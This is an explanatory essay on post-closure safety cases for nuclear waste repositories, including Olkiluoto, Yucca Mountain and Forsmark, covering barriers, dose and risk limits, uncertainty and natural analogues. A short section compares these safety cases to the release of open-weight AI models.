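# Post-closure safety cases for radioactive waste repositories as a precedent for released AI models

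## What a repository safety case has to show

Spent nuclear fuel is uranium fuel that a power reactor can no longer use efficiently. It is intensely radioactive when it leaves the reactor, and parts of it stay hazardous for longer than any state has lasted. Several countries therefore intend to put it in a geological repository, a facility hundreds of metres underground meant to hold radioactive waste permanently. Before a regulator allows construction, the operator has to argue that the repository will be safe enough for tens of thousands of years or more, with nobody watching over it. This structured argument and its evidence are called the post-closure safety case.

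Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues guidance that states may adopt in their own rules. *The Safety Case and Safety Assessment for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (IAEA, 2012) defines a safety case as the whole collection of arguments and evidence for a facility's safety. The performance assessment is the part that uses models to calculate future releases, doses or risks. The IAEA calls this calculation "radiological impact assessment", though, and in the United States a phrase about "total system performance" can refer to the entire case.

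A performance assessment can assume that the copper canisters have sound welds. The safety case must also justify that assumption by explaining how the welding works, how inspectors find a bad weld, and who checks the inspectors. Even a calculated dose far below the limit is weak evidence of safety if nobody can build the repository the model describes. The safety case must also explain why the site suits the waste.

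### Why the fuel goes underground

Spent fuel is a mixture of radioactive nuclides that decay at different rates. A nuclide's half-life is the time in which half of its atoms decay. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which produce much of the heat and penetrating radiation in the first decades, have half-lives of about 30 years, so roughly a tenth of each remains after 100 years. By 10,000 years both are gone, along with practically all the original americium-241, which has a half-life of about 430 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so three quarters of it remains after 10,000 years and some 6 per cent after 100,000. Iodine-129, with a half-life of about 16 million years, hardly diminishes over any of these periods, and most of the uranium decays even more slowly.

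The radioactivity of the mixture as a whole falls steeply at first and then slowly. The Finnish Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK 2015) reviewed the planned repository at Olkiluoto, on Finland's west coast, and put the decline at several orders of magnitude within the first few thousand years. Finnish rules reflect this decline. They require the barriers to prevent releases of long-lived waste into the rock for at least several thousand years, and they require any later releases to stay small.

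A cooling pool or a steel cask can hold the same fuel well for as long as somebody looks after it. The IAEA calls this storage because the waste is meant to be retrieved, whereas disposal involves no intention to retrieve it. The case for disposal is partly ethical, on the principle that the generations that produce the waste should also find the solution and not leave an undue burden to later ones. It also depends on depth. Building and farming rarely disturb more than the top 30 to 50 metres of ground, so several hundred metres of rock protect the waste from most of what happens at the surface. The waste could then reach people mainly through groundwater, which can corrode a container, dissolve some of the fuel and carry nuclides to a well or a lake. The IAEA does not require a repository to prevent this completely and for ever, which it considers impracticable and also unnecessary, since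 the hazard declines.

### Closure and passive safety

Closure is the backfilling and sealing of a repository, after which its safety must not depend on maintenance or monitoring. At Olkiluoto, the operator, Posiva, plans to seal each deposition tunnel once its canisters are in place, which helps the surrounding rock recover from the excavation. It will later fill the remaining tunnels and shafts with clay and crushed rock, and add structures near the surface that make it hard to dig back in. Operation may continue until about 2120. Under Finnish law, the state then takes over responsibility for the waste, and the operator pays it a lump sum for monitoring. STUK notes that people could still recover the fuel after closure, though it would take considerable money and labour, but the safety case must not rely on their doing so.

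Passive safety is protection that comes from materials and geology alone. Institutional control is protection by people and institutions, through guards, land-use rules, records and markers. Regulators welcome institutional control as an additional layer, but the IAEA does not allow a deep repository's safety to depend on it. The repository must meet its safety objective even if all control lapses, and the developer may not justify weaker barriers by assuming that someone will guard the site.

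The argument compares how long the waste stays hazardous with how long institutions can be relied on to control the site. Many states allow a safety case to rely on institutional control for a few hundred years at most. That may be enough for short-lived waste in a shallow facility, because the hazard fades over a similar period, and the IAEA allows control to provide part of the safety there. Even then, it advises assessors to assume that records and markers will neither prevent human intrusion nor make it less likely. Spent fuel stays hazardous for at least a hundred times as long as any credible period of control. Finnish rules therefore require assessors to consider intrusion, typically drilling by people who do not know the waste is there, from as early as 200 years after closure.

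Passive safety covers only the radiation hazard. International inspectors must still account for the fuel after closure so that nobody turns it into weapons. STUK observes that buried fuel becomes more usable for weapons over several thousand years, so the need for inspection grows while the radiation hazard falls.

### The barriers of KBS-3

Posiva and the Swedish waste company SKB developed the KBS-3 design together over several decades. It puts the fuel in copper canisters with cast-iron inserts, packs bentonite (a clay that swells when wet) around each canister, and places them in deep crystalline rock. At Olkiluoto the depth is between 400 and 450 metres. The canister, clay and rock are barriers, meaning engineered or natural components that contain the waste or slow its escape. A barrier's safety function is what the designers rely on it to do.

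The canister has to keep the fuel sealed in and prevent it from starting a nuclear chain reaction. Its copper shell resists corrosion, and its iron insert carries the mechanical load. Designers worry about three ways it could fail. Chemicals in the groundwater could corrode through the copper, a slip along a fracture could shear the canister, or the combined pressure of water, clay and a future ice sheet could crush it.

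The buffer, a layer of bentonite clay around the canister, helps protect it from these outside influences. When wet, the bentonite swells and fills the gaps, so dissolved substances can move through it only by diffusion. It also cushions the canister against small rock movements. If the canister still leaks, the buffer slows the escape of radionuclides. More clay fills the tunnels above, where it holds the buffer in place, supports the surrounding rock and closes off a path that water might otherwise take.

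The rock isolates the waste from people and from changes at the surface, keeps mechanical and chemical conditions steady for the other barriers, and slows any radioactive material that escapes. Choosing the depth involves a compromise, because deeper rock has fewer fractures and slower groundwater, but it is also under more stress and its water is saltier. Permafrost also affects the choice. In Posiva's modelling, it reaches 60 to 240 metres in a dry, cold period of 10,000 years. Reaching 400 metres would take about 100,000 years of such conditions, which Posiva thinks unlikely, but the company still examined how freezing at repository depth would affect the clay and the canisters.

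Posiva assigns no safety function to the fuel itself, but STUK remarks that uranium oxide dissolves slowly in groundwater and that this is a key contribution to safety once a canister has failed.

Finnish law requires complementary barriers, so that neither a deficiency in one safety function nor a predictable geological change puts long-term safety at risk. These barriers still depend on one another. The canister lasts because the clay shields it, and the clay stays in place only under certain conditions in the rock and its water. A fault in one barrier can cause a fault in the next, and much of the analysis consists of tracing such sequences.

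### From a list of processes to a calculated release

Assessors begin by listing the features, events and processes (FEPs) that could affect the repository, such as rock fractures, earthquakes and corrosion. They start from international catalogues and add items specific to their site and design. They then remove items that are very improbable or would make very little difference, and must document why. A mistaken omission is hard to catch later because calculations cannot show the effect of something the modellers left out.

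They also define the safety functions and, where they can, attach a performance target to each. A performance target is a measurable condition that, if met, means the barrier is fulfilling its function, such as a minimum swelling pressure for the clay buffer. Nobody can test whether clay "still works" after 50,000 years, but laboratory measurements and models can at least address whether its swelling pressure stays above a stated value.

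The assessors use these two lists to build scenarios. A scenario describes one course of future events, which need not be a forecast, so that they can work out its consequences. They can work upwards, by combining the FEPs that remained after screening, or downwards, by asking what might defeat each safety function. The IAEA recognises both methods and mentions that teams working downwards may afterwards check their scenarios against a list of FEPs.

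Posiva uses three kinds of scenario for Olkiluoto. In the base scenario, every barrier performs as intended, except that one or a few canisters have a manufacturing defect from the start. The defect is included because without a leaking canister there would be no release to calculate. Variant scenarios cover incidental departures from the base scenario that let radionuclides out. Disturbance scenarios cover unlikely events, such as a rock movement that cuts through a canister. The IAEA guide describes a further type, the "what if" case, in which analysts impose exaggerated conditions on a barrier to find out how robust it is, even though those conditions may be physically impossible.

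For each scenario, the assessors describe how they believe the system behaves (a conceptual model), express this in equations, and turn the equations into computer code. For a leaking canister, the calculation follows radioactive material from the dissolving fuel through the clay and the fractures in the rock to a lake or well, and from there into food and drink. It ends with hypothetical people, whom Finnish rules define as a self-sustaining family or small village that lives near the site, where exposure is highest, and gets its household water and food from the surroundings. Nobody can predict how people will live thousands of years from now, so the assessors assume present-day bodies and eating habits, though they do allow for changes in ground and sea level.

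### Dose, risk and release limits

A dose limit caps the radiation that such a person may receive in a year. Natural background radiation gives a person a few millisieverts (mSv) a year. The IAEA sets the limit at 0.3 mSv a year for exposure through natural processes that affect a repository. In Finland, the decree that STUK applied in 2015 was stricter and limited the most exposed people to less than 0.1 mSv a year.

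A risk limit takes account of probability as well. In its simplest form the calculation is

risk per year = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × annual dose × chance of serious harm per mSv)

In radiation protection, the last factor is usually taken to be about 5 in 100,000 per mSv. Someone certain to receive 0.3 mSv in a year therefore faces a risk of about 1.5 in 100,000 that year, which is consistent with the IAEA's alternative limit, a risk of the order of 1 in 100,000.

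Posiva's rock-movement scenario shows how far dose and risk can diverge. If a movement cut through one canister 200 years after closure, the most exposed people would receive up to about 3 mSv a year. That is thirty times the Finnish limit, though no more than they already receive from natural sources. Posiva then ran a probabilistic analysis in which the movement could occur at any time between 200 and 50,000 years, and the expected dose was below 0.1 mSv. STUK accepted the result because the decree lets operators weight unlikely events by their probability. However, the expected value alone does not show that the dose could reach 3 mSv. The IAEA warns of "risk dilution", in which multiplying by a small probability hides the impact of a severe event, and notes that decision makers learn more when they see the dose and its probability separately.

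A release limit caps how much of each nuclide may enter the living environment. In Finland it takes over from the dose limit after the period for which assessors can estimate human exposure with sufficient reliability. The decree makes that period at least several millennia, and Posiva calculated doses for 10,000 years. Since several nuclides may escape together, they share one allowance. If R₁ is the average release of one nuclide and L₁ its limit, and so on for the others, the requirement is

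R₁/L₁ + R₂/L₂ + R₃/L₃ + … < 1

STUK must set the limits for the individual nuclides so that the effects are at most comparable with those of natural radioactive materials in the Earth's crust.

The measure changes from dose to release because a dose depends on how people live. Calculating a dose 60,000 years ahead requires assumptions about where people will settle and what they will grow and drink, perhaps after an ice sheet has reshaped the landscape. A release depends mostly on copper, clay and deep rock, which change far more slowly. Some assumption about exposure is still needed, but the regulator now makes it once, when it sets the limits, and the operator no longer has to defend assumptions about how people will live in the far future.

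The Finnish release limit is more lenient in one respect, because operators may average releases over as much as 1,000 years. A ten-year pulse therefore counts at a hundredth of its actual height, although averaging does not reduce the exposure of people who drink the water in that decade. Posiva applied the averaging rule to releases caused by rock movements 40,000 and 155,000 years after closure, and these were about ten times below the limits. In the base and variant scenarios, releases were about 10,000 times below the limits.

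The supporting arguments also change with the period being assessed. For the early period, the IAEA expects the case to rely mainly on evidence that the canisters stay intact. Later, when they can no longer be counted on to do so, the case relies mainly on the stability of the fuel, the slow movement of groundwater and the stability of the rock. If the waste is still hazardous when the calculations stop, the operator has to continue with simplified estimates and qualitative arguments. In every period, a calculated dose is an indicator that regulators compare with a criterion, not a prediction of how many people will fall ill.

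### Stating the uncertainties

Assessors may be wrong about which events will happen, whether their equations represent those events, or what numbers go into the equations. They usually address this by running several scenarios, comparing rival models, and varying the input values. Some of the uncertainty comes from real variability, such as the range of fracture sizes in a body of rock, which measurements can describe. The rest comes from ignorance, which further research sometimes reduces, but any probability an analyst assigns to it is a judgement.

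A common response is to be deliberately pessimistic about what the barriers can do. Where the margin is as wide as in Posiva's base scenario, an operator can do this and still stay under the limit. But an assumption that moves nuclides out of the repository too quickly leaves too little behind, which understates the dose to somebody who later drills into the waste. Several pessimistic values combined may also describe a repository that could not exist. And if an operator replaces them with realistic values in a later edition to stay under a limit, outsiders may suspect manipulation.

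The alternative is to run the model many times with values drawn at random from probability distributions. This covers the range better, but the draws may combine values that cannot occur together, and somebody has to justify the distributions. The IAEA recommends using pessimistic, realistic and probabilistic calculations side by side. Under American rules, the regulator must then have a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, meaning justified confidence rather than certainty.

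Operators do all this repeatedly. Finnish rules call for an updated safety case every 15 years and again before closure, and SKB's *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022), the main safety report for the Swedish site, was revised in December 2025. Until closure, operators can still switch to a different barrier if they find that one is weaker than the designers thought.

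### Releasing an open-weight model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes such models from fully open-source software, since developers often keep the training data and code private, and stresses that nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the developer gives up. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for downloaded copies, and its tests of the original are poor evidence about versions that others have altered. AI developers now write safety cases too, and one for an open-weight release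 has to rest on what the developer built in and found out before release, much as a repository's case does at closure. That likeness is an inference from the two situations and the reason for comparing them.

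## The standard of proof for distant futures

A regulator who licenses a nuclear reactor can watch it run and order repairs, but one who licenses a waste repository has to approve a forecast that nobody alive will be able to check. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation standards, the Department of Energy (DOE) has to show that its repository will meet them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges whether the DOE has shown this. Someone also had to decide how certain the NRC must be that the repository will meet the standards.

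### Reasonable expectation and reasonable assurance

The EPA issued its general standards for spent fuel and other long-lived waste, 40 CFR 191, in 1985. It acknowledged in them that proof in the ordinary sense is unavailable over such long periods. The standards instead require a "reasonable expectation", based on the record before the regulator, that the repository will comply. The EPA used the phrase again in 40 CFR 197, which it wrote only for Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert. From 1987, this was the only place where Congress allowed DOE to investigate a repository for spent fuel.

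The federal regulation now in force, the eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, defines "reasonable expectation." The NRC must be satisfied, on the full record, that the repository will comply. DOE need not offer absolute proof, which is impossible. Its assessors must allow for the greater uncertainty of long projections and examine the full range of defensible values, not only the extremes. They may not leave out an important parameter merely because it is hard to quantify. The *Reasonable expectation* clause in the NRC's own licensing rule has almost the same wording.

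EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) explains the condition about extremes as a safeguard against misleading analysis, though the condition can look like a concession to the applicant. Very pessimistic assumptions can draw attention away from the processes that matter, and they may not even be pessimistic. Analysts often deal with uncertainty through a bounding analysis, a calculation meant to come out worse than anything that could really happen. EPA warned that the result may not be a bound if analysts do not understand the uncertainties well.

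The NRC had long used a different phrase, "reasonable assurance", for reactors. EPA thought it unsuitable for a repository because it came from licensing engineered systems with fairly short lives, where operators can verify projections and correct problems. The NRC had since applied it to decommissioning and to shallow burial of waste, but never to anything as complex as Yucca Mountain.

Several people who commented on the draft rule suspected that the new phrase, "reasonable expectation", would let in weaker science. They had some reason to, since the draft called it "less stringent" than the reactor standard. In the final version, EPA stood by the comparison only in the sense that decades of observation can confirm a forecast for a reactor but not for a repository. It denied that the science could be less rigorous. For example, DOE was not to use experts' estimates in place of field or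 laboratory studies that it could reasonably carry out, or to skip useful measurements for convenience.

These two positions are compatible, because a regulator can insist on the best obtainable evidence and still end up less certain than a reactor inspector would be. But EPA deliberately left the NRC to decide most of the question of how much certainty is enough. EPA required the mean of the calculated doses to meet the limit and set no statistical confidence level, although it had set one when it certified a repository for military waste in New Mexico.

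Suppose, for example, that DOE runs its model 100 times, and that 95 runs give a dose of 0.1 mSv a year and five give 10 mSv. The mean is about 0.6 mSv, so the repository would pass a test that limits the mean to 1 mSv, even though one run in twenty gives ten times that dose. The five high runs do raise the mean, whereas the median would be 0.1 mSv with or without them.

Other critics called "reasonable expectation" new, untested and legally dubious. EPA replied that a federal appeals court had upheld the concept in 1987 and that the certification of the New Mexico repository had already used it. Nobody had tried reasonable assurance for a deep repository. Some critics thought the matter belonged to the NRC, and EPA answered that the commission could choose its own approach as long as it kept the elements EPA had listed.

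Nevada pressed the objection in a lawsuit that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The state argued that the NRC had replaced a time-tested standard, approved by the Supreme Court, with a vague one. The NRC's lawyers answered that there was "no consequential difference" between the two, and repeated at the hearing that they were the same in substance. Nevada welcomed the concession, and the judges did not rule on the point. The EPA, however, had described the repository standard as necessarily less stringent than the one for reactors. Neither phrase seems likely to decide a close case by itself. The same difficulty applies to STUK's conclusion that doses from Olkiluoto would stay below the Finnish limits "with high probability".

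### The 10,000-year limit in court

Nevada had more success with its complaint about the period the dose limit covered. The 2001 rule limited the dose to 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal. DOE also had to calculate the highest dose after that period and publish it in an environmental impact statement, but no limit applied to it.

The dispute centred on a sentence in the Energy Policy Act of 1992 that told the EPA to obtain advice from the National Academy of Sciences and to issue standards "based upon and consistent with" that advice. The academy reported in 1995 that it saw no scientific basis for ending the compliance period at 10,000 years or any other fixed number of years. In its view, assessors could analyse most of the repository's physical and geological behaviour for as long as the site's geology remained stable, about a million years. The greatest risk might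 not arise for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The academy therefore recommended testing compliance at the time of greatest risk, within the period of geological stability.

The EPA still kept the 10,000-year period. According to the D.C. Circuit, the agency doubted that models could give meaningful projections over hundreds of thousands of years, even if they could produce numbers. It already used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous materials and in its general repository standards, as did many foreign programmes. A period reaching to the peak dose would have been unprecedented, and a shorter one would focus attention on things people control, such as the design. The agency also thought that the academy had not fully addressed changes in climate and human behaviour. DOE agreed, and called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

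The D.C. Circuit found the statute ambiguous, so the EPA could choose its own reading as long as it was reasonable. The judges held that it was not, because the agency had adopted the limit that the academy had rejected. A calculation with no limit attached did not fix this. The judges wrote that the case might have gone differently if the EPA had started from the peak dose and then adjusted the standard for policy reasons. They struck down the 10,000-year period in both agencies' rules and told the EPA either to revise it or to ask Congress for permission to depart from the academy's advice.

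The D.C. Circuit decided only what one statute required for one site, and expressly left open whether a 10,000-year limit would otherwise be arbitrary. In 1987, another appeals court had accepted the same period for the general standards, where no statute tied the EPA to the academy's advice.

The two sides agreed on more of the science than the litigation suggests. The NRC accepted that one could calculate the performance of metal and rock for much longer than 10,000 years, but doubted that anyone could say much about human exposure over the same period, in which even human evolution would almost certainly occur. The academy was, if anything, more pessimistic about people, and thought that one could extrapolate their activities for a few hundred years at most. But uncertainty about people is almost as strong an objection to projections for year 9,000 as for year 900,000. The EPA had already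 dealt with this problem for the first 10,000 years by telling DOE to assume that people would live as the site's neighbours do now, and it could do the same for later years. The argument about climate and geology is better, since those projections do become less reliable with time.

A cut-off also allows a repository to pass the test without reducing the eventual dose. If the waste containers last slightly longer than the compliance period, almost all the releases happen after it ends. The academy quoted an earlier study's criticism that the 10,000-year cut-off "makes compliance rather easy". Nevada claimed that the NRC knew the peak dose would probably exceed the dose limit.

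Both sides claimed victory. According to Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain*, the Energy Secretary was pleased that the court had dismissed every challenge to the choice of site, while Nevada's attorney general said Yucca Mountain was "stopped in its tracks". The ruling did not stop the project, and DOE applied for a construction licence in June 2008.

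### A limit for a million years

Four months later, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) replaced the rejected provision with a two-stage standard. The dose limit stays at 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years, then rises to 1 mSv a year until a million years after disposal. The same two limits apply to doses from human intrusion, which assessors represent by a single borehole drilled through a decayed waste package. Separate limits on contaminated groundwater still end at 10,000 years. All of these provisions were still in the eCFR in August 2026.

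At the usual conversion of 5 in 100,000 per mSv, the early limit of 0.15 mSv a year corresponds to a yearly risk of serious harm of about 0.75 in 100,000, and the later limit of 1 mSv a year corresponds to 5 in 100,000. The later limit is more than three times the IAEA's 0.3 mSv.

Whether the dose limit should rise at all is debatable. A regulator might argue that applying a strict limit to a crude projection would reject repositories because of faults in the model, not in the design. But a dose that was hard to foresee is no less harmful to the person who receives it in the year 12,000. Greater uncertainty makes both unexpectedly low and unexpectedly high doses more plausible, so it does not by itself favour a looser limit.

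The million-year calculation is possible partly because the rule fixes many of its assumptions. DOE calculates the dose to a hypothetical person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside the controlled area around the repository. This person eats what residents of the nearby town of Amargosa Valley eat today and drinks two litres of local well water a day. DOE must assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they were when it applied for its licence. It must model changes in geology, groundwater and climate, but after 10,000 years it may represent the new climate by constant conditions, with values the NRC supplies, and may assume a constant corrosion rate.

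DOE may also ignore any event with a chance of less than 1 in 100 million per year. Over 10,000 years, this amounts to a chance of at most 1 in 10,000. But the eCFR applies the same cut-off to the whole million years, and over that period an event just below it has a chance of nearly 1 in 100. Fixing assumptions in this way avoids endless argument about unknowable futures, but it leaves some real uncertainty out of the calculation.

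### Several kinds of evidence for one claim

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) advise operators to support the calculated doses with several independent kinds of evidence for the same safety claim. Operators do this because no single model can be checked over the whole period. Besides the full performance assessment, they usually use simple bounding estimates, safety indicators other than dose, and natural analogues.

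In their essay *Final thoughts*, the nuclear waste specialists Ewing and Grambow (2025) explain why one would want evidence other than dose calculations. They point out that even the scientists who work on these calculations have little confidence in their realism. A regulator may still trust the results as upper bounds, which can be enough to show compliance. But if the calculated dose is already a hundred times below the limit, Ewing and Grambow argue, a new calculation that puts it ten thousand times below adds no confidence, while evidence of a different kind might.

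A simple estimate has the advantage that an outsider can check it. Some countries plan to put their waste in thick layers of clay rock, where water barely flows and dissolved substances move by diffusion. The time that a substance needs to diffuse through a layer is roughly

t ≈ L² / D

where L is the thickness of the layer and D measures how fast the substance spreads. With illustrative values of 50 metres and 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second, t is about 800,000 years. Because the thickness enters as a square, half as much clay would give only a quarter of the time.

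Ewing and Grambow describe a bounding case for the same kind of repository, in which analysts assume that all the waste dissolves in the surrounding water as soon as the container fails. The calculated doses still meet the limits, so the safety argument does not depend on how fast the waste dissolves, which is disputed. It still depends on the assumptions about the clay being correct.

An alternative safety indicator is a result other than dose, such as the quantity of radioactive material leaving the rock each year, which assessors can compare with the amount that natural rocks release. The Finnish release limits follow this approach. But such an indicator usually comes from the same model of canister, clay and rock as the dose, so an error in that model affects both.

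Natural analogues are arguably more independent evidence. They are natural or archaeological systems that have undergone similar processes for a very long time. Ewing and Grambow cite field evidence that soluble substances such as chlorine have taken many millions of years to migrate through clay. Researchers have also compared laboratory corrosion rates for waste melted into glass with the corrosion of volcanic glass that formed in the ocean. No experiment could last as long, but nobody chose the starting conditions or kept records, so geologists have to reconstruct the conditions and what happened afterwards.

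### The natural reactors at Oklo

The best-known analogue for spent fuel is a group of uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon. In 1972, French analysts found that a sample of uranium from the mine contained 0.717 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, whereas natural uranium almost everywhere contains 0.720 per cent. Parts of the ore body had less than 0.5 per cent. The missing uranium-235 had undergone fission in the ground about two billion years ago.

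This could happen then because uranium-235 decays faster than the more common uranium-238. Two billion years ago it made up about 3.7 per cent of natural uranium, a share similar to that in modern power reactor fuel. Groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going. The reaction stopped when its heat drove the water off, and resumed when the rock cooled and the water returned. The reactors ran on and off for several hundred thousand years and left the same kinds of fission products and plutonium that spent fuel contains.

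The plutonium decayed long ago, but geochemists can still work out where it went. Fission produces the metal neodymium in a characteristic mixture of isotopes, and most of it stayed in the ore, so its quantity shows how much fission took place. Plutonium-239 decays into uranium-235. If the plutonium had moved before decaying, some of the ore would now contain less uranium-235 than the amount of fission can explain, and there would be a surplus elsewhere. The measurements indicate that most of the plutonium stayed close to where it formed. Among the other products, most of the xenon, iodine and caesium and much of the strontium left the uranium mineral.

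Oklo therefore supports the claim that uranium oxide, the main material of spent fuel, can survive underground for an immense time while retaining plutonium, even with water present. Ewing and Grambow use it as evidence about how fuel lasts and what it releases over billions of years. They also stress how much depends on oxygen-poor water, in which uranium oxide hardly dissolves. Olkiluoto has such water at depth. At Yucca Mountain, DOE planned to put the tunnels about 300 metres above the water table, where air can reach the fuel, so the comparison with Oklo is much weaker there.

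Oklo had no copper canisters or bentonite, so it provides no evidence about either. Geologists also know the present state of the ore better than they know how water flowed through it over two billion years, so they have difficulty deriving a reliable dissolution rate. They can study only the deposits that survived, and would not know if groundwater had completely dissolved ten other natural reactors. Oklo therefore shows that long containment is possible, but not how often it happens.

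The Oklo analogue also offers little reassurance about the nuclides that tend to dominate the calculated dose. Ewing and Grambow think that suitable rock can safely contain plutonium and similar heavy elements, and that the main problem for a deep repository is often the long-lived fission products that move easily. Iodine-129 is one of these, and iodine escaped from the ore at Oklo. The analogue is strongest on the containment of heavy elements, where many safety cases already have a good margin.

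An analogue also doesn't narrow the calculated range of doses. If the model gives a range of 0.001 to 1 mSv a year, adding a chapter on Oklo to the safety case won't change it. The range changes only if researchers extract a number from the site, such as an upper limit on a dissolution rate, and defend its use in the model. Otherwise the analogue only makes it more believable that the model includes the right processes, which is still useful. Ewing and Grambow complain that the arguments for the durability of waste often serve public relations more than science.

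### When arguments share an assumption

Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose that three arguments support the safety of a repository, and that each would have a 1 in 5 chance of supporting it even if the repository were unsafe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three would support an unsafe repository is 1 in 125.

Now suppose that all three depend on one assumption, and that if it is false they all mislead. If q is the probability that the assumption is false, and p is each argument's chance of misleading when it is true, then

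chance that all three mislead = q + (1 − q) × p³

With q at 5 per cent and p still at 1 in 5, the result is about 5.8 per cent, seven times as high as before. A fourth argument of the same kind lowers it only to about 5.2 per cent, and further arguments cannot bring it below 5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Beyond a certain point, an operator gains more by checking the shared assumption than by adding arguments.

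A dispute in the Nevada case shows how hard it is to get independent assurance from the separate parts of a repository. The NRC's older repository rules set a minimum performance for each major part, so that the safety case did not rest on any single one. For Yucca Mountain, the NRC dropped these minimums and judged the repository as a whole, although it still required both natural and engineered barriers. Nevada objected that the new rules did not require any barrier to give protection substantially independent of the others. The NRC answered that estimates for the parts shared many, if not all, of the uncertainties in estimates for the whole, and so might never have given truly independent assurance. The D.C. Circuit accepted this explanation and found that Congress had required multiple barriers but had not required them to be independent.

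The NRC's point is sound, but it also implies a greater need for some other kind of evidence. If separate tests of the barriers share the overall model's uncertainties, they can't provide an independent check on that model.

Ewing and Grambow are more hopeful about redundancy, meaning several barriers that could each give comparable protection for some period. Waste glass, for example, might hold its contents for about 100,000 years, and clay rock for millions. They accept that such barriers are not independent, since the glass lasts longer if the clay keeps water away. They still argue that an operator who can show what each barrier might contribute no longer needs one vast model of how all the barriers interact. That seems too generous where one event could damage two barriers together, because studying each barrier separately would not reveal that risk. Their comparison with aviation,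 where layered precautions have made crashes very rare, has a similar weakness. Airlines learn from faults and near misses, but a closed repository provides no such lessons in time to be useful.

Ewing and Grambow are more persuasive about a common misuse of redundancy. When new research casts doubt on one barrier, defenders of a project sometimes reply that it does not matter because the other barriers are sufficient. They object that defenders who say this give up redundancy as an argument for safety. An operator cannot count a barrier as additional protection and also treat evidence against it as irrelevant.

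One way to look for a shared assumption is to suppose it is false and see which arguments are left. If the tunnel seals in the clay repository leak and let water flow along the tunnels, the estimate of 800,000 years fails, because it is based on diffusion through 50 metres of intact clay. Water moving at a centimetre a year would cover the same distance in 5,000 years. The natural chlorine record doesn't help, because it formed before the tunnels were dug. The bounding case also fails, because it relies on the clay to hold back dissolved waste. The argument from the fuel's durability still holds, provided the water flowing along the tunnels contains little oxygen.

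## Sweden's Forsmark repository and the dispute over copper corrosion

In March 2011 the Swedish waste company SKB applied to build a KBS-3 repository at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast north of Stockholm. It plans to bury about 6,000 copper canisters of spent fuel there, some 500 metres down. The application is supported by a post-closure safety case called SR-Site, whose main report is SKB's *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011).

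SKB has since updated the analysis, publishing new reports in early 2023 and revising the main one in December 2025. According to SKB (2023), the update adds a decade of research and confirms the earlier conclusion that a safe repository at Forsmark is possible. The update reuses most of the 2011 calculations of how radioactive material would escape. The calculated doses are very low in both editions, mainly because SKB expects the copper to last. Whether it will last became the most contested question in the Swedish licensing process.

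### A risk of one in a million

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) sets a risk limit where Finland and the United States start from a dose limit. A representative person in the most exposed group may face a risk of serious harm of at most one in a million per year. To turn this into a dose, one divides by the chance of harm per unit of dose. SSM's rules use an older international value of 7.3 in 100,000 per mSv, which counts fatal cancers, some non-fatal ones and hereditary damage:

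0.000001 ÷ 0.000073 per mSv ≈ 0.014 mSv a year

The Swedish limit works out to 14 microsieverts (µSv, thousandths of a millisievert), or 20 µSv with the more usual factor of 5 in 100,000. Both figures are much stricter than the Finnish limit of 0.1 millisieverts or the American limit of 0.15 millisieverts.

In SKB's central calculation, the average dose peaks at 0.2 µSv a year, about a seventieth of the limit. The average covers many simulated futures, and nothing leaks in most of them. In its guidance, SSM asks applicants to address risk dilution, so the doses in the individual simulations also matter.

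### How a canister could fail

SKB could not rule out two kinds of canister failure. One could begin during an ice age, if meltwater from an ice sheet reaches the repository through a fracture. Meltwater contains very little salt, so the bentonite clay around a canister can break up into fine particles that the water carries away. Once enough clay has gone, groundwater flows directly past the copper and brings dissolved sulphide, which corrodes it. Corrosion is much slower while the clay is in place, because sulphide can only reach the copper by diffusing through the clay.

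A simple mass balance shows how much sulphide it takes to corrode through the copper shell. Each mole of sulphide consumes two moles of copper. Suppose the clay no longer covers half a square metre of a shell 5 centimetres thick. That patch contains about 3,500 moles of copper, so 1,750 moles of sulphide would destroy it. If each cubic metre of groundwater carries 0.01 moles of sulphide, that would require 175,000 cubic metres of water. A flow of 175 litres a year would deliver this in a million years, and doubling either the flow or the sulphide concentration would halve the time. The numbers are illustrative, but this dependence on flow and sulphide is why SKB expects corrosion to penetrate the shell only in the few deposition holes where both are high.

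The other way a canister can fail is by shearing. An earthquake, perhaps as the land rebounds after an ice sheet melts, can make a nearby fracture slip, and if that fracture crosses a deposition hole, it can shear the canister inside. SKB designs the canister to survive a slip of 5 centimetres and intends to reject holes that large fractures cross. Some fractures may escape detection, so a small probability of shear failure remains.

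For each of these routes, SR-Site estimated an expected 0.1 canister failures over a million years. If failures are independent, there is about a 90% chance that no canister fails by that route. The estimate also allows a rough check for risk dilution. If an average dose of 0.2 µSv a year comes from about one future in ten, the dose in that future is about 2 µSv a year. This is well below the limit, so the averaging does not hide an unacceptable dose in the central corrosion case.

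SKB calculates that the rock reduces the dose from a corroded canister only by a factor of about three. The canisters most likely to fail are beside fast-flowing fractures, which also carry the leaked material away. Clay, copper and rock are therefore all weakest in the same few places, and multiplying average values for the three barriers would overstate the protection. SKB avoids this by modelling the flow at individual deposition holes.

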